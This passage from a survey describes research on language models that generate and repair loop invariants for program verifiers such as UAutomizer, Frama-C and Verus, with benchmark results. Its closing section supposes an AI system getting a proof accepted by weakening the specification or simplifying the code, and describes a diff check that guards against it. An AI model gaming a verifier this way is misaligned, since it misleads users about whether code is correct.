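Loopy has to supply an inductive set of invariants because Frama-C does not search for them. UAutomizer does, so it could confirm "s ≥ 0" by finding "i ≥ 0" on its own. A "verified" invariant in Quokka's results is therefore true, but it may not be inductive by itself or strong enough to prove the goal.

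Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. The programs average 52 lines, and some have several loops or functions. GPT-5.2 produced a verified invariant for 710 programs, Claude Opus 4.5 for 689 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B for 342.

The gain in solved programs was far smaller. With GPT-5.2's invariants, UAutomizer solved 21 programs that it could not solve alone within a 60-second limit, but only one when the limit was 500 seconds. On this benchmark, the model mostly saved time on proofs that UAutomizer would have found anyway.

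The benchmark partly explains this result. Wei and colleagues wanted to measure speed, so they concentrated on programs that UAutomizer can solve, which leaves little to gain at the longer limit. They also tried 47 programs that the developers of LEMUR had selected because UAutomizer failed on them even after ten minutes. Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24 of these, and LEMUR with the same model solved 20. A model's invariants can therefore help a verifier solve some programs that it fails on alone.

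Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which verification ran out of time, to see why so many invariants did not help. Only seven of the invariants were false. Nineteen repeated the goal word for word, four nearly did, and nine were trivial, such as simple bounds.

Wei and colleagues print one example that is essentially the summation function. The goal was y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y+1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. They count this as a failure to break the problem into simpler parts. But the formula is inductive and strong enough to prove the goal, and a proof by hand would use it, so the failure is partly due to the verifier.

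Showing GPT-5.2 two worked examples raised the number of its invariants that were verified from 710 to 764. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the number to 639, perhaps because the reasoning used up time without improving the invariants enough. The scratchpad in the 2023 study had no time limit. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the newest models in these tests, and both now have stronger successors.

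### Generating and repairing invariants

Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, measured how well models generate invariants and repair failed ones. They used 210 small problems for which earlier work had found a valid invariant, gave each model 50 tries per problem, and checked the answers with Z3.

GPT-4o solved 40% of the problems with a plain prompt, 49% with instructions on how to find an invariant, and 76% with two solved examples of similar problems. Instructions and examples together gave 78%, the best result in the study, but that figure excludes the 53% of prompts that were too long for the model.

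Some of the examples revealed much of the answer. One that Akhond and colleagues print has the same starting values and loop as the problem. Its goal is slightly stronger, requiring x = 0 where the problem requires only x ≠ 1. Any invariant that solves the example therefore solves the problem too, so the model could copy it.

The experiment also showed that GPT-4o had the lowest success rate on Hoare's condition for an arbitrary pass through the loop. When it had to satisfy only one condition at a time, it succeeded on 15% of problems for this one, compared with 45% for the start of the loop and 40% for the exit. A true property such as "s ≥ 0" can fail the condition for an arbitrary pass.

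GPT-4o could repair few of the 420 failed invariants it was given. It fixed 6% when the prompt included the condition each invariant had violated, and 16% when the prompt also included the variable values that broke the condition. Some of these repairs only deleted a stray word that had caused a syntax error. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

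### Better training data

The 2023 study fine-tuned a model on Daikon's output, some of which may be false. Wei and colleagues instead trained a model with 7 billion parameters on invariants that are true by construction, which the verifier UAutomizer produced for synthetic programs. The model improved only from 419 verified invariants to 431.

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the form of the labels. In one example, x starts at 0 and y at 100. Each pass of the loop adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y, until y is no longer positive, and the goal is to prove that x > y at the end. UAutomizer produced a 603-character invariant listing 21 alternatives, such as "x ≥ 42 and y ≥ 26". A person would write 5x + 3y = 300, which stays true because each pass adds 15 to the left side and subtracts 15 from it. Once y ≤ 0, this equation means x must be at least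 60, so x > y.

Their system, Wonda, turns the first kind of label into the second. It removes redundant brackets, type conversions and clauses that are always true. A language model then proposes up to four simpler versions of each invariant that is still long. These may be wrong, so UAutomizer checks each one with the same two queries as in Quokka, and Wonda keeps only those that pass both. This produced 7,284 examples.

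The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, then wrote an invariant that UAutomizer could verify. "Hard" problems are those that took UAutomizer on its own more than 15 seconds.

| Training labels | 123 hard problems | 239 easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 42.3% |
| UAutomizer's raw invariants | 29.3% | 26.9% |
| Wonda's cleaned invariants | 44.4% | 50.8% |

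Training on true but convoluted labels made the model worse on the easy problems. Replacing Daikon with a verifier would therefore not have been enough to fix the 2023 training method. Daikon's labels at least had short, regular forms that a model could learn.

GPT-5.2 still verified far more often, on 72.4% of the hard problems, compared with 43.4% for a Wonda-trained model with 14 billion parameters. But GPT-5.2 took longer to answer, so both averaged about 163 seconds per problem, compared with 193 for UAutomizer alone.

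In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) produced training data by damaging correct invariants. They started from 1,600 verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their 26 kinds of edit include deleting a clause and shifting a bound. In the summation, "i ≤ n" might become "i < n", which fails at the start if n = 0. Each training example contains the damaged invariant and the verifier's error message, with the original invariant as the answer. One correct program can yield many examples.

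On 472 test programs, with one attempt per method, the share that Gemma-4-E4B could verify rose from 8.1% to as much as 50.8%, and Qwen3.5-4B's share rose from 9.3% to 53.6%. Most of this improvement did not depend on the damaged invariants. When King and Koutavas removed invariants and trained Gemma to fill them in, its share reached 44.3% with about 3,000 examples. Training it on damaged invariants alone reached at most 45.8%, with about 18,000 examples.

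Training on both kinds of data worked better than training on filling in alone, but it took about seven times as much training. The damaged examples were meant to teach the models to repair failed attempts, yet the models gained little from doing so. With up to five attempts and the verifier's feedback after each, Qwen's result rose only from 53.6% to 54.4%.

### SmartInv and ABSINT-AI

Pei, now at the University of Chicago, has continued to work on invariants and program analysis. *SmartInv* (Wang, Pei and Yang, 2024) infers invariants for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Code alone may not reveal what a contract is supposed to do. For example, a comment might state that only the owner can withdraw funds, while the code lacks that check. SmartInv therefore has a model read the comments and documents along with the code. Unlike Daikon's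 invariants, which describe what a program did in its test runs, SmartInv's describe what the contract should do. A prompting method called Tier of Thought takes the model through the contract's structure in stages, and SmartInv uses the resulting invariants to detect bugs.

*ABSINT-AI* (Wang, Pei and Solar-Lezama, 2025) used a language model inside a static analyzer for JavaScript. The analyzer uses abstract interpretation, the technique that replaced exact values with ranges in the previous section. It must also simplify objects in memory, because a program can create any number of them. Most analyzers apply one fixed rule to all objects. If the rule groups objects that behave differently, the analyzer warns of bugs that cannot occur.

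In the 2026 version of *ABSINT-AI*, presented at ICML, a language model chooses how to simplify each object, using clues such as variable names. In the 2025 experiments, false alarms fell by up to 70%, and the analyzer kept its guarantee of never missing a bug. As with Quokka, this guarantee comes from the conventional analysis, so it holds even when the model is wrong.

### ExVerus: repairing proofs with counterexamples

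The closest successor to the 2023 study is *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also from Pei's group. It writes and repairs proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The user supplies the code and its specification, and ExVerus has to add the loop invariants and other hints that Verus needs.

When a proof fails, Verus may report only that an invariant was "not satisfied at end of loop body", which does not show whether the invariant is false or merely not inductive. A counterexample would help, but Verus translates programs into a form that makes counterexamples hard to find. For a function that finds the largest number in an array, the translation was 7,083 lines long. Z3 returned "unknown" and produced a 3,130-line log describing an array of 1,681 elements, most with unspecified values.

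ExVerus has a language model write a much smaller query about the failed condition alone, in terms of the original variables. For the same function, the model assumed an array of two elements, and Z3 returned the array [−1, −1] with a supposed maximum of 0. The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. ExVerus tests counterexamples to invariants by copying the loop body into a separate function, inserting the values and having Verus check the invariant before and after one pass. If the complaint was that a pass breaks the invariant, a genuine counterexample must satisfy it before the pass and violate it afterwards.
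2. A model decides whether the program could ever reach the state in the counterexample. If so, the invariant is false and needs replacing. If not, the invariant may be true but not inductive, and needs strengthening.
3. The model writes up to five repairs. For invariant errors, ExVerus picks the one that rules out the most confirmed counterexamples.
4. Verus checks the new proof. If it fails, the process starts again, for up to ten rounds.

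The candidate "s ≥ 0" for the summation shows the difference in step 2. A pass through the loop can make it false only if i starts out negative, which never happens in the program, so the right repair is to keep "s ≥ 0" and add "i ≥ 0". Daikon could not make this distinction, because it works only from states the program has reached.

The table gives the share of tasks solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. The simplest alternative returns Verus's error message to the model and asks it to try again. AutoVerus, an earlier system, uses handwritten repair advice for each type of error.

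| Source of tasks | Tasks | Error messages only | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 146 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| DafnyBench, translated | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| LeetCode | 28 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| HumanEval | 68 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |

AutoVerus was designed for an older version of Verus and does worse on the current one, so the fairer comparison is with the baseline that uses only error messages. ExVerus clearly leads that baseline on HumanEval but leads by only one task on LeetCode. Weaker models often gained more. On VerusBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 60.3% to 71.9%.

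Yang and colleagues also tested a version that gave the model counterexamples without confirming them or using the specialised repair prompts. With Sonnet 4.5, this version solved 84.9% of VerusBench and 29.4% of HumanEval, hardly more than with error messages. Most of the gains therefore came from the confirmation and repair steps, which may also explain why Akhond and colleagues gained so little from pasting counterexample values into a prompt.

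ExVerus also did well on programs altered to look unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues made 266 such programs from VerusBench, for instance by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. With Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus solved 90.6% of them and the error-message method 86.8%. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 81.6% and 61.3%.

*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) describes the group's next system, TopoVerus, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write the counterexample itself, along with an explanation and a repaired proof, in a single output. Nothing guarantees that the counterexample is valid. During training, the model receives a reward if Verus accepts the proof, and a further reward for putting invariants in a useful order. In the summation, "i ≥ 0" should come before "s ≥ 0", which depends on it.

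TopoVerus solved 61.6% of 471 problems at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sonnet 4.5. This lead is uncertain because more than half the problems were altered programs of the kind used for ExVerus. Sonnet solved only 62.0% of them here, although it had solved 86.8% in the earlier paper by retrying with error messages. On 53 tasks from real systems software, such as a memory allocator, Sonnet solved 75.5% and TopoVerus 30.2%.

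### Trusting code written by AI

If an AI system writes both a program and its proof, a person does not have to read the proof or trust the system, because a sound verifier will reject any invalid proof. The person still has to read the specification, because the proof covers only the property stated there. If the specification of the summation requires only "return ≥ n", a function that returns n will pass. Yang and colleagues warn users not to confuse "verifier-passing with correct intent", and recommend human review where the stakes are high.

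An AI system could also get a proof accepted by changing what it has to prove. It might weaken "return = n(n+1)/2" to "return ≥ 0", or replace the loop with something simpler. Sun and colleagues guard against this with a separate program that compares the repaired file with the original. If anything other than the proof hints has changed, the model gets no reward in training and the problem does not count as solved in testing.

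Invariants inferred from a program's behavior cannot replace a specification. If a programmer mistakenly writes "i <= n" in the summation loop, the function returns (n+1)(n+2)/2. A tool could infer that formula from test runs or the code, and a verifier could prove it, but the function would still be wrong. The intended result has to come from another source, such as the documents that SmartInv reads or the person who asked for the program.
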